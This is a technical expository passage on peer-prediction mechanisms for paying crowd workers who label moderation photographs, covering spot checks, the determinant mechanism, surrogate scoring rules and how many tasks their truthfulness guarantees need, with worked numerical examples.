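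Gao and colleagues prove that no rule based only on workers' reports can avoid this problem without prior knowledge of how observations are distributed. If honest reports and low-effort signals follow the same pattern, the rule has to pay the same for both, so every worker prefers the equilibrium in which everyone reports the low-effort signal. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show that Correlated Agreement is safe if the intended observations would earn more than any alternative could. The less skilled workers are far from meeting that condition, because their intended observations would earn 0.125, against 0.5 for the alternative.

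One remedy is to check each report against a trusted answer with probability p. The operator can pay a constant amount for the rest, as in the scheme described earlier, or score them against a peer's reports. Gao and colleagues prove that the second option needs at least as many checks as the first, even though it uses more information.

To see why, suppose the operator pays 10 cents per point and scores checked reports in the same way as before, but with a perfect trusted evaluator in place of the peer. The less skilled worker expects 0.25 points, or 2.5 cents, on a checked photograph if she works honestly, and nothing if she reports the cheap signal. With constant pay for unchecked reports, honest work is dominant if

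2.5p > 1,

which means checking more than 40% of reports.

Now suppose the operator scores the unchecked reports against peers. If everyone is honest, each worker nets 2.5p + 1.25(1 − p) − 1 cents per photograph. If everyone uses the cheap signal, each gets 5(1 − p). At p = 0.4, that is 0.75 cents for honesty and 3 cents for the cheap signal. For honesty to pay at least as well, the condition is

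2.5p ≥ 1 + 3.75(1 − p),

so the operator has to check at least 76% of reports. The extra term on the right is the advantage that the cheap signal has in the peer-scored part. The operator could instead try to break up the cheap equilibrium by making a lone worker want to leave it. That takes even more checks here, over 80%, because a worker who leaves gives up 5 cents on every unchecked photograph and gets nothing from her peers in return.

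Higher pay widens the gap because the reward for coordinating grows along with the reward for accuracy. At $1 per point, the operator needs to check just over 4% of reports if it pays a constant for the rest, but about 62% if it uses peers instead.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had proved a more encouraging result about trusted answers. If there is any chance that a trusted person also reports on each task, honest work by everyone is essentially the only equilibrium under their rule. The two results differ because of the low-effort signal. Without one, an idle group earns nothing from its peers, so a worker who has a 1% chance of facing a perfect trusted evaluator expects 0.0025 points from honest work and 0 from idling. She will work if the operator pays more than $4 per point, although the operator would then owe honest workers about 50 cents per photograph. When the others all report a shared low-effort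 signal, joining them earns her about 0.495 points, compared with 0.0025 for honest work, so she does better by joining them at any rate of pay.

### How far the result reaches

Gao and colleagues' theorem applies to any rule under which the low-effort-signal equilibrium exists and pays workers at least as much as honesty when there are no checks and effort is no burden. They show that all the peer-prediction rules they knew of that need no prior knowledge meet this condition if the low-effort signal takes each value equally often. For rules that also ask workers to forecast other people's answers, the proof requires symmetric scoring rules. They also assume that workers are indifferent to risk and treat all objects alike, and that the operator wants to minimise checks but doesn't care how much it pays out. The last assumption suits a teacher who awards marks better than a company that pays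 cash.

Peer prediction also has to meet a demanding standard in this comparison, because honesty must be the best equilibrium for every worker even though the others could all coordinate on the file name. If the operator assumes that workers will settle on the honest equilibrium, peer prediction needs no checks in the example, since two honest workers earn 1.25 cents each for one cent of effort. A scheme that relied on checks alone would still have to check 40% of reports. *Spot Check Equivalence* describes the negative result as a finding within Gao and colleagues' model, and proposes its own measure partly to quantify how much money peer prediction can save when expert answers are expensive.

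So the choice depends on how easily workers can coordinate. Classmates who grade one another's essays can quickly agree to grade by length. Strangers on a crowdsourcing platform would have to pick the same irrelevant feature and attach the same answers to it, which seems much harder unless the feature is obvious. Gao and colleagues also leave open whether an operator could do better by checking suspicious patterns of reports more often, instead of checking at random.

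### The case for equilibrium notions

For some questions, an equilibrium guarantee is the only kind available. Kong's example is a survey that asks whether people like particular restaurant chains. No expert can supply the correct answer for someone else, so there are no gold tasks, which Deep Bayesian Trust needs to start. But people's tastes are correlated, and a payment rule based on peers' answers can use that correlation to reward honest answers.

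Most of these rules also need less information from the operator than Deep Bayesian Trust does. Dasgupta and Ghosh's score needs neither base rates nor workers' error rates, and in Kong's model, workers may disagree about how common each answer is. Correlated Agreement needs only the signs of Δ. Workers may differ in ability as long as the signs are the same for every pair of workers, and they don't have to know the signs if they trust the operator to use the correct ones.

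The better rules also make the lazy equilibria much less tempting. A group that idles together under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score earns less than it could, and Goel and Faltings concede that this makes such equilibria unattractive. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations in which workers gradually move towards better-paid strategies. In these simulations, honesty was considerably more stable under rules that make it the best-paid outcome.

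As with the diagonal score, the advantage shrinks if the operator has to add a constant to keep payments from going negative. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score. At 16 cents per point, an idle group would then earn 16 cents per photograph, while honest workers would net 17 cents.

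## What can be guaranteed from peers' reports alone

An operator with no trusted answers can guarantee more than that honest reporting is an equilibrium. Kong's determinant rule makes honest reporting at least as good as any other uniform strategy, whatever the peer does. Liu and Chen do something similar for yes/no questions, using one extra fact about the tasks. But neither rule is DUSIC, because honest work sometimes only ties with another strategy, or loses to it once effort is taken into account. Two short proofs show that no formula based on peers' reports alone could avoid this.

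### When every peer is idle

Suppose every peer ignores the photographs. The operator can use any payment rule, including one that scores a worker's whole batch at once, compares it with any number of peers' reports, and takes into account what the operator knows about how common violations are. Let r be the worker's list of reports, z all the peers' reports, and π(r, z) her pay. Since z is unrelated to what she sees in the photographs, averaging her pay over z gives an amount g(r) that depends only on her own list.

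On the flagged photographs, the less skilled worker sees a violation 40% of the time. If each photograph is an independent draw from the queue, her honest reports on a batch of 20 follow the same pattern as 20 tosses of a coin that comes up "yes" 40% of the time. Another worker could toss such a coin without looking at the photographs. Each possible list of reports has the same probability for both workers, so both expect the same average of g(r), but the one who tosses the coin saves 20 cents of effort. Tossing the same coin for every photograph is a uniform strategy, so the rule isn't DUSIC. Higher pay doesn't help, because it raises both incomes equally. Even if effort cost nothing, honest reporting would earn no more on average than tossing the coin.

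The proof no longer holds once the operator has a reference answer whose connection with the truth doesn't depend on what the workers do. Gold tasks provide one, but the reference can be imperfect. Goel and Faltings allow any *oracle*, meaning a source whose trustworthiness matrix is known to the operator and has rows that are not identical. An expert who is right 80% of the time would qualify. Knowing that 40% of the photographs break the rules is not enough, because it doesn't show which ones do.

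Papers on rules without trusted answers therefore build an exception into their definitions. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, call it inevitable that honesty pays strictly more only when the peers' reports carry information about the truth. They require only that the average of the peers' reports differs between the two possible truths, which can hold even if every peer misreports. Kong's definition is stricter because it requires at least one suitable peer to be honest.

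Neither definition covers the decision to do the work. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, describes dominant truthfulness as a guarantee for workers who already have their observations, and warns that it may not motivate enough effort to get them. Kong and Schoenebeck show that, under suitable rules, each worker does the work if she believes that more than a certain number of her peers are working honestly. That number is lower for workers who find the task easier.

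### Why reversing every answer ties with honesty

Relabelling is a separate problem that remains even if the work takes no effort and everyone observes something useful. Suppose half of the photographs break the rules and every worker is right nine times in ten on both kinds. If everyone is honest, any two workers agree on 82% of photographs, with "yes" and "no" equally common among the answers they agree on. If everyone reverses every answer, the reports follow the same pattern. If one worker reverses her answers and her peers don't, or they all do and she doesn't, she agrees with each of them on only 18%.

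A worker's expected pay can depend only on the pattern of reports, because that is all the operator sees. Her expected pay is a if she agrees with her peers 82% of the time and b if she agrees with them 18% of the time.

| Worker's strategy | Peers honest | Peers reverse every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Work and report honestly | a | b |
| Work and report the opposite | b | a |

For honesty to be strictly dominant, a would have to exceed b in the left column and b would have to exceed a in the right. Both cannot hold, so the operator can achieve at most a tie, with a = b. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule sets a above b, so honest work loses when the peer reverses.

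This example relies on the two kinds of photograph being equally common. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* gives a more general proof for rules that have to work for every pattern of observations. Let U be the matrix whose entry U[x, z] is the probability that the worker observes x and the peer reports z. If she reports honestly, her expected pay is some function F(U). If she uses the reporting matrix S, the probabilities become SᵀU, where Sᵀ is S with rows and columns exchanged. Deterring all garbling means that

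F(SᵀU) ≤ F(U) for every S and every U.

Let Q be a relabelling. Then F(QU) ≤ F(U). But QU is also a possible pattern of honest observations, and undoing the relabelling turns it back into U, so the same inequality gives F(U) ≤ F(QU). Therefore F(QU) = F(U). This argument does not apply to other kinds of garbling, because nobody can undo them. For example, once a worker has changed half of her "no" answers to "yes", no further processing can recover which ones they were.

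Kong and Schoenebeck had already proved the related result that no rule that works without prior knowledge can pay strictly more for honesty than for every relabelling. They consider the remaining guarantee strong, because relabelling seems unnatural and risky and takes as much effort as honesty. A few trusted answers would usually let the operator notice a reversal and undo it.

### Paying for dependence

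What remains is dominant truthfulness, which allows honesty to tie with relabelling. Kong and Schoenebeck found a general way to get it. The operator pays a worker according to how strongly her reports and a peer's reports depend on each other. The measure of dependence, D, has to be zero when the two sets of reports are unrelated. It also has to satisfy the *data processing inequality*,

D(S(X); Y) ≤ D(X; Y),

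where X is what the worker observes, S(X) is what she reports and Y is what the peer reports. In words, a worker who processes her own answers can't make them depend more strongly on the peer's.

Every reporting rule is a way of processing X, so the inequality shows that honesty pays at least as much as any other rule. The inequality holds however the peer arrived at Y, so honesty is dominant and not just an equilibrium. It requires that the worker know about Y only through X. A worker who could talk to the peer before reporting might add information about Y that her own observations didn't contain.

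The best-known measure of this kind is Shannon's mutual information,

Σ U[x, z] · log₂( U[x, z] / (u(x) · w(z)) ),

where u(x) and w(z) are the overall shares of the worker's answer x and the peer's answer z. Suppose half of the photographs break the rules, and that the worker and her peer are both as accurate as the less skilled worker. If both are honest, then

U = [[0.365, 0.185], [0.185, 0.265]],

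and their mutual information is about 0.046 bits. If the worker reports half of the 0s she sees as 1s, it falls to about 0.015 bits. If she gives a constant answer it is zero, and if she reverses everything it stays at 0.046.

However, the operator doesn't know U and has to estimate the payment from a limited number of tasks. No formula applied to a fixed number of reports has an average equal to Shannon's measure for every U. The obvious method, using the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, tends to show dependence where there is none. Two workers who each toss a fair coin for 20 photographs would appear to share about 0.04 bits on average, almost as much as the two honest workers actually share. A worker who hardly ever sees a violation could then raise her pay by tossing coins if her peer does the same. The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of tasks goes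 to infinity.

### The determinant mechanism

Kong solved this problem with a measure that has no logarithm. For yes/no tasks, the determinant of U is

det U = U[0,0] · U[1,1] − U[0,1] · U[1,0],

which is zero when the two workers' answers are unrelated. The operator can estimate products of probabilities without bias by using a different task for each factor.

Suppose the worker and her peer share ten photographs. The operator splits them into two groups of five before looking at the reports. In the first group, the worker reports 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the peer reports 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. In the second, the worker reports 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the peer reports 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The operator counts how often each pair of answers occurs, with rows for the worker's answer and columns for the peer's:

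M₁ = [[2, 1], [0, 2]] and M₂ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]].

The determinants are 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 4 and 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, so the worker earns 4 × 1 = 4 points. If she had answered 0 throughout, the bottom row of each matrix would have been all zeros, so she would have earned nothing.

To find the average payment, consider one group of m photographs. The product of two cells, such as M[0,0] · M[1,1], counts the ways to pick one photograph from each cell. No photograph can be in both cells, so the two are always different photographs, and the workers' answers on them are independent. There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different photographs, which gives

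E[det M] = m(m − 1) · det U.

For the two honest workers, det U = 0.365 × 0.265 − 0.185² = 0.0625. For groups of five, the average determinant is 20 × 0.0625 = 1.25. The groups don't overlap, so the average payment is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56 points.

The operator needs two groups because squaring the determinant of a single group would turn chance deviations in both directions into positive pay, so coin-tossers would earn something. With separate groups, the deviations cancel on average. But a payment is negative whenever the two determinants have opposite signs, which can happen even if both workers are honest. Kong notes that the operator can add a constant to the payments or rescale them without affecting the incentives.

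Now suppose the worker uses a reporting matrix S. The matrix of reports becomes SᵀU, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so det U is multiplied by det S in both groups. Her expected pay is therefore

(det S)² × the honest pay.

| Worker's reporting | S | det S | Factor (det S)² | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Reverse every answer | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | −1 | 1 | 1.56 |
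| Always answer 0 | [[1, 0], [1, 0]] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report a seen 0 as 1 half the time | [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 1]] | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Reverse one answer in ten at random | [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]] | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

For any number of answers, det S lies between −1 and 1 and reaches these limits only for honesty and relabelling, so garbling never earns more than honesty. With two answers, det S is the factor d from Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Their reward was proportional to d · d′, while Kong's is proportional to d² · d′², so honest work no longer earns a loss when a peer reverses every answer. If the peer is idle, d′ = 0 and every strategy earns nothing.

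When effort has a cost, the worker must judge how likely that last possibility is. Suppose the operator pays 20 cents per point, so that honest work against an honest peer earns about 31 cents for ten photographs and takes effort worth 10 cents. A worker who thinks her peer is either honest or idle should work only if she puts the chance of honesty above 32%. If the operator averages her pay over many peers, she should work only if she thinks more than 32% of them are honest. This is an example of Kong and Schoenebeck's threshold, which higher pay lowers but never removes, as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

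A worker's pay also depends on how accurate her peers are, unlike under Deep Bayesian Trust, but this doesn't change how workers rank. When tasks have a ground truth and workers make independent mistakes, each pairwise payment is on average proportional to the product of the two workers' quality scores. Kong uses this to prove that if at least three workers are informative, the difference between two workers' expected pay is proportional to the difference between their scores. An operator could therefore use the payments to find its better workers without checking any answers.

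### When answers are easy to confuse

The determinant rule doesn't need Goel and Faltings' condition on ability. Someone who often mistakes serious violations for mild ones would earn more under the diagonal score by misreporting, but under Kong's rule her best choice is to report what she sees. Unfortunately, she earns almost nothing for it. Her proficiency matrix,

A = [[0.9, 0.05, 0.05], [0.2, 0.4, 0.4], [0.05, 0.45, 0.5]],

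has a determinant of only 0.0175, because its last two rows are nearly the same. If the three truths are equally common, the expected pay for two such workers is 0.0175⁴ times that of two perfect workers, or about one ten-millionth. To motivate them, the operator would need an enormous scale, and a lucky batch would then cost it a fortune. If it merged the two kinds of violation into one answer, the same workers would earn about 38% as much as perfect ones.

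In some cases honest pay is exactly zero even though the workers' answers are related. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* gives the example

U = (1/18) × [[3, 1, 2], [1, 3, 2], [2, 2, 2]].

When the worker observes 0 or 1, the peer is three times as likely to report that answer as to report the other of the two. But the third row is the average of the first two, so the determinant is zero. Kong's definition of a suitable peer excludes this case by requiring det U ≠ 0.

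The same paper proves that, when both workers choose from the same number of answers, (det U)² is a factor in the expected pay under every rule that uses a fixed number of tasks, pays nothing on average for unrelated reports and deters all garbling for every U. Every such rule therefore pays zero on average wherever the determinant is zero. For yes/no questions with four or five shared tasks, *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared determinant is the only measure, apart from its scale, that satisfies the data processing inequality for both workers. With six tasks, other measures become possible.

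### Correcting a peer's errors without gold tasks

For yes/no questions, Liu and Chen instead score a worker's report against a peer's, but adjust the points so that her average score is what she would have earned against the ground truth. They call this a *surrogate scoring rule*, and they borrowed the adjustment from research on training machine-learning systems with unreliable labels.

Suppose for now that the operator knows the peers' error rates. Let e₀ be the share of harmless photographs that they report as violations, and e₁ the share of violations that they report as harmless. Let v(a, y) be the score the operator would give to report a if it knew that the truth was y. The corrected score φ(a, z) depends on the peer's report z instead:

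φ(a, 1) = [(1 − e₀) · v(a, 1) − e₁ · v(a, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

φ(a, 0) = [(1 − e₁) · v(a, 0) − e₀ · v(a, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

The flagged photographs can be scored with the earlier rule of 10 points for a correct "no" and 15 for a correct "yes". If the peers have the less skilled worker's error rates, e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.3, the corrected points are as follows.

| Worker's report | Peer reports "no" | Peer reports "yes" |
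|---|---|---|
| "No" | 14 | −6 |
| "Yes" | −6 | 24 |

If the worker reports "yes" on a photograph that breaks the rules, the peer agrees 70% of the time, and she averages 0.7 × 24 − 0.3 × 6 = 15 points. If she reports "yes" on a harmless photograph, the peer agrees 20% of the time, and she averages 0.2 × 24 − 0.8 × 6 = 0 points. She would have earned the same amounts if her reports had been scored against the correct answers. The less skilled worker therefore expects 9 points from honest work, the same as with gold photographs.

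The drawback is that payments depend more on luck. For a given report, the gap between the two possible payments is the original gap divided by 1 − e₀ − e₁. Here it doubles from 15 to 30 points for a "yes". If peers were right only 55% of the time on each kind of photograph, the gap would be 150 points.

### Finding the error rates

The operator doesn't know e₀ and e₁, but it can work them out from how often peers agree. Liu and Chen's *uniform dominant truth serum* sends every task to at least three workers. To score one worker, the operator uses the others' reports to estimate three frequencies: how often one peer reports "yes" (c₁), how often two peers both do (c₂), and how often three peers all do (c₃). If p is the share of photographs that break the rules, and peers make independent mistakes, then

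c₁ = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀

c₂ = p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₀²

c₃ = p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₀³.

Suppose the operator finds that c₁ = 0.40, c₂ = 0.22 and c₃ = 0.142. It calculates

a = (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²) = 0.054 / 0.06 = 0.9

b = (c₁c₃ − c₂²) / (c₂ − c₁²) = 0.0084 / 0.06 = 0.14,

and solves x² − ax + b = 0, which gives 0.7 and 0.2. The photographs therefore fall into two groups, one in which peers report "yes" 70% of the time and one in which they do so 20% of the time. For the overall rate to be 40%, the first group must contain 40% of the photographs.

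The agreement rates can't show which group contains the violations. They would be the same if 40% of the photographs break the rules and honest peers catch 70% of them, or if 60% break the rules and the peers reverse their answers, reporting "yes" on only 20% of violations and on 70% of harmless photographs. Liu and Chen prove that agreement among four or more peers would add no information. To separate the two explanations, the operator needs to know from an outside source whether more or less than half of the photographs break the rules. If violations are in the minority, the peers must be honest, with e₁ = 0.3 and e₀ = 0.2.

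If the same peers were reversing every answer, the operator would find groups with "yes" rates of 80% and 30%, containing 60% and 40% of the photographs. Using the same bit, the operator identifies the smaller group as the violations, so e₁ = 0.7 and e₀ = 0.8. The denominator 1 − e₀ − e₁ becomes −0.5, which swaps the two columns of the points table, and honest work again earns 9 points. The bit therefore lets the operator break the tie between honesty and reversal, which it couldn't do while it knew nothing about the base rate.

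### What the truth serum pays when peers are idle

If the peers ignore the photographs, two of them both report "yes" only as often as they would by chance, so c₂ = c₁². (If they all answer "yes", for example, all three frequencies are 1.) The estimated error rates then satisfy e₀ + e₁ = 1, and the rule gives the worker zero points whatever she reports. The table shows her earnings per photograph at one cent per point, after the cost of effort.

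| Worker's strategy | Peers honest | Peers reverse every answer | Peers idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and report honestly | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| Work and report the opposite | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Always answer "no" | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The first two columns satisfy DUSIC, but the third does not, so Liu and Chen claim strict dominance only when the peers' reports are informative, and weak dominance otherwise. Even weak dominance holds only before the cost of effort is counted.

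The rule does better than the determinant mechanism when only some of the peers are idle. If half of them work honestly and half guess, honest work earns half as much under the determinant mechanism as it would if all the peers were honest. Under the truth serum, the correction restores the full 9 points on average. As with the references in Deep Bayesian Trust, the operator needs a margin in practice, so Liu and Chen's rule pays nothing when the estimated size of 1 − e₀ − e₁ is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1 and peers who are either idle or as good as the less skilled worker, more than a fifth of the peers must be honest for the rule to pay. A crowd split evenly between honest and reversing workers would also fail the test, since the two halves cancel out.

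### What the truth serum assumes

The one bit of outside information has to be right. If violations are in the minority but the operator believes they are in the majority, it will mistake honest peers for reversing ones. Honest work by the less skilled worker would then earn 3 points and reversing 10. Liu, Wang and Chen think the bit is usually easy to get. In their example, the operator may not know the replication rate of a journal's scientific studies but does know whether most of them replicate.

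The method fails if exactly half of the photographs break the rules, because the two groups are then the same size and the bit can't distinguish them. Liu and Chen suggest adding some tasks with known answers to one side, or removing some. But an operator who has known answers could use them as gold tasks instead.

Each worker's error rates must also be the same for every task, and workers must use uniform strategies. These assumptions are less restrictive here than in rules that compare one pair of workers over a long batch, because a worker may do as few as two tasks. The operator needs many tasks and many workers in total, since it estimates the error rates of the whole crowd rather than of a single peer.

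Liu, Wang and Chen extend the method to workers who report probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a study will replicate. The operator turns a peer's 70% forecast into a reference answer by drawing "yes" with probability 0.7, then applies the same correction. If the underlying scoring rule is strictly proper and the peers are informative, workers do best to report the probabilities they actually believe.

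The assumption that workers make independent mistakes is the hardest to check. Suppose the peers all answer "yes" when the file name ends in 0, 1, 2 or 3, without looking at the photographs. Then c₁, c₂ and c₃ are all 0.4, and the equations give "yes" rates of 100% and 0%, so the idle peers appear to be perfect. A worker who also follows the file names earns 12 points per photograph, while the less skilled worker earns 6 for honest work. Liu, Wang and Chen assume there is no such side information.

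## How many tasks the guarantee needs

The truth serum and Deep Bayesian Trust rely on estimates of how accurate peers are, so their guarantees would be exact only with an unlimited number of tasks. The determinant rule doesn't estimate anything about the workers, and its guarantee for yes/no questions is exact with four shared tasks.

### Exact guarantees and limiting ones

A guarantee that holds only in the limit can fail by chance in any finite batch. Suppose an operator using Deep Bayesian Trust tests each worker on 30 gold photographs, half of them violations, and admits a worker's batch to the pool if the estimated R is above 0.3 or below −0.3. A worker who tosses a coin for each photograph has a true R of 0 but will pass about 10% of the time. Anyone scored against that batch earns nothing on average, whatever she does, so a worker who expects such a peer is better off skipping the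 work. Adding gold photographs soon makes this risk negligible, though never zero. With 100, the coin-tosser passes only about 0.2% of the time.

Kong compares several rules based on peers' reports by the number of tasks they need. The table adds the rules that use gold tasks.

| Rule | Guarantee | Tasks for an exact guarantee | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal score | DUSIC | K gold tasks, one per answer | Gold answers |
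| 1/Prior score | DUSIC | 1 gold task | A gold answer and the base rates |
| Deep Bayesian Trust | DUSIC | No finite number | A few gold answers and the base rates |
| Truth serum (yes/no) | Dominant truthfulness | No finite number in total, but as few as 2 per worker | Which truth is more common |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule (yes/no) | Strong truthfulness | 2 per worker | Workers who tend to be right |
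| Correlated Agreement, signs known | Informed truthfulness | 2 per worker | The signs of Δ |
| Correlated Agreement, signs estimated | Informed truthfulness | No finite number | Nothing |
| Shannon mutual information | Dominant truthfulness | No finite number | Nothing |
| Kong's determinant rule | Dominant truthfulness | 2K shared tasks | Nothing |

The approximate version of Correlated Agreement needs a number of tasks proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². Halving ε, the most that anyone could gain by being dishonest, therefore takes four times as many tasks.

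### What a fixed batch can pay for

A fixed number of tasks limits which payments are possible. Suppose two workers share n tasks, and let U be the matrix of probabilities for each pair of reports. The probability of any sequence of n pairs is a product of n entries of U. The expected pay is a weighted sum of these products, so it is a polynomial of degree at most n in the entries of U. Conversely, an operator can pay any such polynomial on average by using a different task for each factor, as the determinant rule does. Shannon mutual information contains a logarithm and isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of tasks is enough to pay it on average.

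For small batches of yes/no questions, *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* identifies which polynomials deter all garbling and pay nothing for unrelated reports, when one formula has to give both workers a reason to be honest. Since unrelated reports must earn zero, the polynomial must be zero whenever det U is, so it has det U as a factor. The polynomial also can't be negative, because a worker can always get zero by ignoring her observations. Since det U can be positive or negative, the factor has to be squared. The square has degree four, so three tasks are not enough.

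With four tasks, only a constant can multiply (det U)². With five, the extra factor could be a weighted sum of the four probabilities in U. But relabelling must not change the pay, so the weights have to be equal, and since the probabilities add up to one, the factor is a constant again. One of the measures that become possible with six tasks is

16 (det U)² · (1 + a² + b²),

where a is the difference between the worker's shares of the two answers, and b is the same difference for the peer. It pays more when one answer is much more common. Take ordinary uploads, of which 5% are violations, and workers who are right nine times in ten. Honest workers report "no" 86% of the time, so a and b are both 0.72 and the pay is about twice what the determinant alone would give.

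### More than two answers

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* proves that the guarantee needs at least 2K shared tasks when each task has K possible answers. The determinant rule achieves the guarantee with 2K tasks, so the minimum is six tasks for three possible answers and ten for a five-star rating.

The proof starts with an answer that a worker never uses. Suppose she can report 0, 1 or 2 but never observes a 2. If she randomly reports some of her 0s as 2s, she loses no information, because merging the two answers would restore her original reports. Her expected pay must therefore stay the same. If the reports she labelled 2 carried slightly more information about the peer than her remaining 0s, merging them would lose information, so her expected pay would have to be at least as high as before. The random split therefore minimizes her expected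 pay, and if that pay is a smooth function, such as a polynomial, small shifts of probability around the split have no first-order effect on it. Comparing each used answer with the unused one shows that she could gradually turn all her 1s into 0s without changing her expected pay. She would then give the same answer to every task, which earns zero, so her original expected pay must also have been zero.

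Suppose two workers can perfectly distinguish harmless photographs from mild violations, and the form also lets them report serious violations, but the queue contains none. Under any such rule, both workers therefore earn nothing on average.

The proof then extends this result to every U in which one row is a non-negatively weighted sum of the others. This forces the polynomial to vanish wherever the determinant does. Because the pay can't be negative, the determinant must again appear squared. The determinant of a K × K matrix is a sum of products of K probabilities, so its square has degree 2K.

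### Workers with different answer sets

The result is more severe if the two workers choose from different numbers of answers. Suppose one worker grades photographs as harmless, mild or serious, and her peer only answers "yes" or "no". If a rule uses a fixed number of tasks, pays nothing for unrelated reports and deters all garbling, the expected pay of the worker with three options is zero.

To see why, imagine that she could observe what the peer will report. She would need only two of her three answers to pass this on, so the third would go unused and her expected pay would be zero. Her real observations can't be more informative about the peer's report than the report itself, so they are a garbled version of it. Garbling can't raise her expected pay, which can't be negative, so it is zero too. The yes/no worker doesn't have this problem, and a version of the determinant rule can pay that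 worker using four tasks.

The operator can't avoid this result by merging "mild" and "serious" before applying the determinant rule. Suppose that out of 100 photographs, the first worker sees 45 as harmless, 30 as mild violations and 25 as serious, and the peer reports "yes" on 5, 10 and 25 of these. If the first worker reports honestly, the determinant after merging is 0.40 × 0.35 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.13. If she reports every mild violation as harmless, the determinant is 0.60 × 0.25 − 0.15 × 0 = 0.15. Her expected pay depends on the square of the determinant, so it rises by about a third. The simplest solution is to give both workers the same options.

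### Four tasks for any number of answers

An operator can get by with four tasks, whatever the answer sets, if it gives up deterring some kinds of misreporting. The same paper proposes paying an estimate of

Σ (U[x,z] − u(x) · w(z))²,

where u(x) and w(z) are again the overall shares of the two workers' answers. This is the squared distance between the actual pattern of reports and the pattern that unrelated reports would produce. It has degree four and is positive whenever the two workers' reports are related at all.

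The payment is zero if the worker's reports on the first two tasks differ. If they are the same, both workers receive:

- 1 point if the peer's reports on tasks 1 and 2 match
- minus 2 points if the peer's reports on tasks 1 and 3 match
- 1 point if the peer's reports on tasks 3 and 4 match.

A worker who relabels her answers earns the same as an honest one, because relabelling moves the differences to other rows without changing their size. If her reports are unrelated to what she saw, she earns nothing. If she reports honestly with probability λ on each task and otherwise picks an answer without regard to what she saw, she earns λ² times the honest pay. The rule deters these strategies and any mixture of them, whatever uniform strategy the peer uses. With two answers, these strategies and their mixtures cover everything a worker can do, and the measure is 4(det U)².

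With three answers, it doesn't cover merging. The paper gives the example

U = (1/12) × [[3, 1], [0, 4], [3, 1]],

in which a worker with three answers faces a peer with two. Honest reports earn 1/12 on average. If she reports every 2 as a 0, she earns 1/9. Both answers make the peer's first answer more likely by the same amount, and merging them adds these differences before the operator squares them.

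Merging destroys no information about the peer in this example, but a worker can also gain when merging does destroy information. If the three truths are equally common in the queue, the two workers who often mistake serious violations for mild ones each earn about 0.042 on average when both are honest. If one of them reports every mild violation as serious, her average pay rises to about 0.056. Merging is also a natural shortcut for lazy workers, like the students who give a one to every essay that deserves a one or a two. The four-task rule therefore suits yes/no questions better than rating scales, although it saves the most tasks on rating scales and the determinant rule already works with four tasks on yes/no questions.

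### When the average is right but the worker can't tell

An exact guarantee does not determine how long honest work takes to pay off. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* gives the steadiest way to pay the determinant measure for four yes/no tasks, on a scale where two perfect workers average one point if both answers are equally common. The workers earn 8/3 points if they give one pair of reports on two tasks and the opposite pair on the other two, for example if both report 0 on two tasks and both report 1 on the other two. They lose 4/3 points if each of the four possible pairs occurs once. They earn nothing for any other batch of reports.

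Suppose half of the photographs break the rules and both workers are honest but have the less skilled worker's accuracy. Each earns 0.0625 points on average, but they score zero in 86% of batches, lose points in about 8% and gain points in only 6%. A colleague who always answers "no" always scores zero. The honest workers therefore have a higher average than this colleague, but in any one batch they are more likely to score lower than higher.

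This already improves on Kong's original version, which divides the tasks into two fixed groups. With two tasks in each group, that version would pay 4, −4 or 0 points on the same scale. Averaging over all possible divisions leaves the expected pay unchanged and reduces the standard deviation from about 1.05 to 0.77. The paper proves that no other method using the same fixed number of tasks has a lower variance.

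More tasks help, but slowly. The table uses the paper's variance formula and again assumes that half of the photographs break the rules.

| Shared photographs | Standard deviation, both workers right 90% of the time (average pay 0.41) | Standard deviation, both less skilled (average pay 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The standard deviation falls to half the average pay at about 27 photographs for the accurate workers and about 250 for the less skilled workers. Far fewer photographs are needed when the answers are known. With 20 such gold photographs, half of them violations, the less skilled worker's diagonal score would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.19.

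Kong also gives a general bound on how many tasks make the scores stable, but it is too loose to use for planning. Under this bound, it takes tens of millions of photographs to have a 90% chance of keeping the less skilled worker's pay within 50% of its average. Even a crude calculation from the exact variance gives only about 2,400.

### Letting the number of tasks vary

An operator that hands out tasks one at a time can sometimes stop early. For example, if the first three photographs all produce the same pair of reports, the four-task payment will be zero whatever happens on the fourth. Stopping once the payment is certain reduces the average to at most 3.75 tasks. The operator can then run a five-task version a quarter of the time and still average at most four tasks. This lowers the less skilled workers' standard deviation from 0.77 to 0.71.

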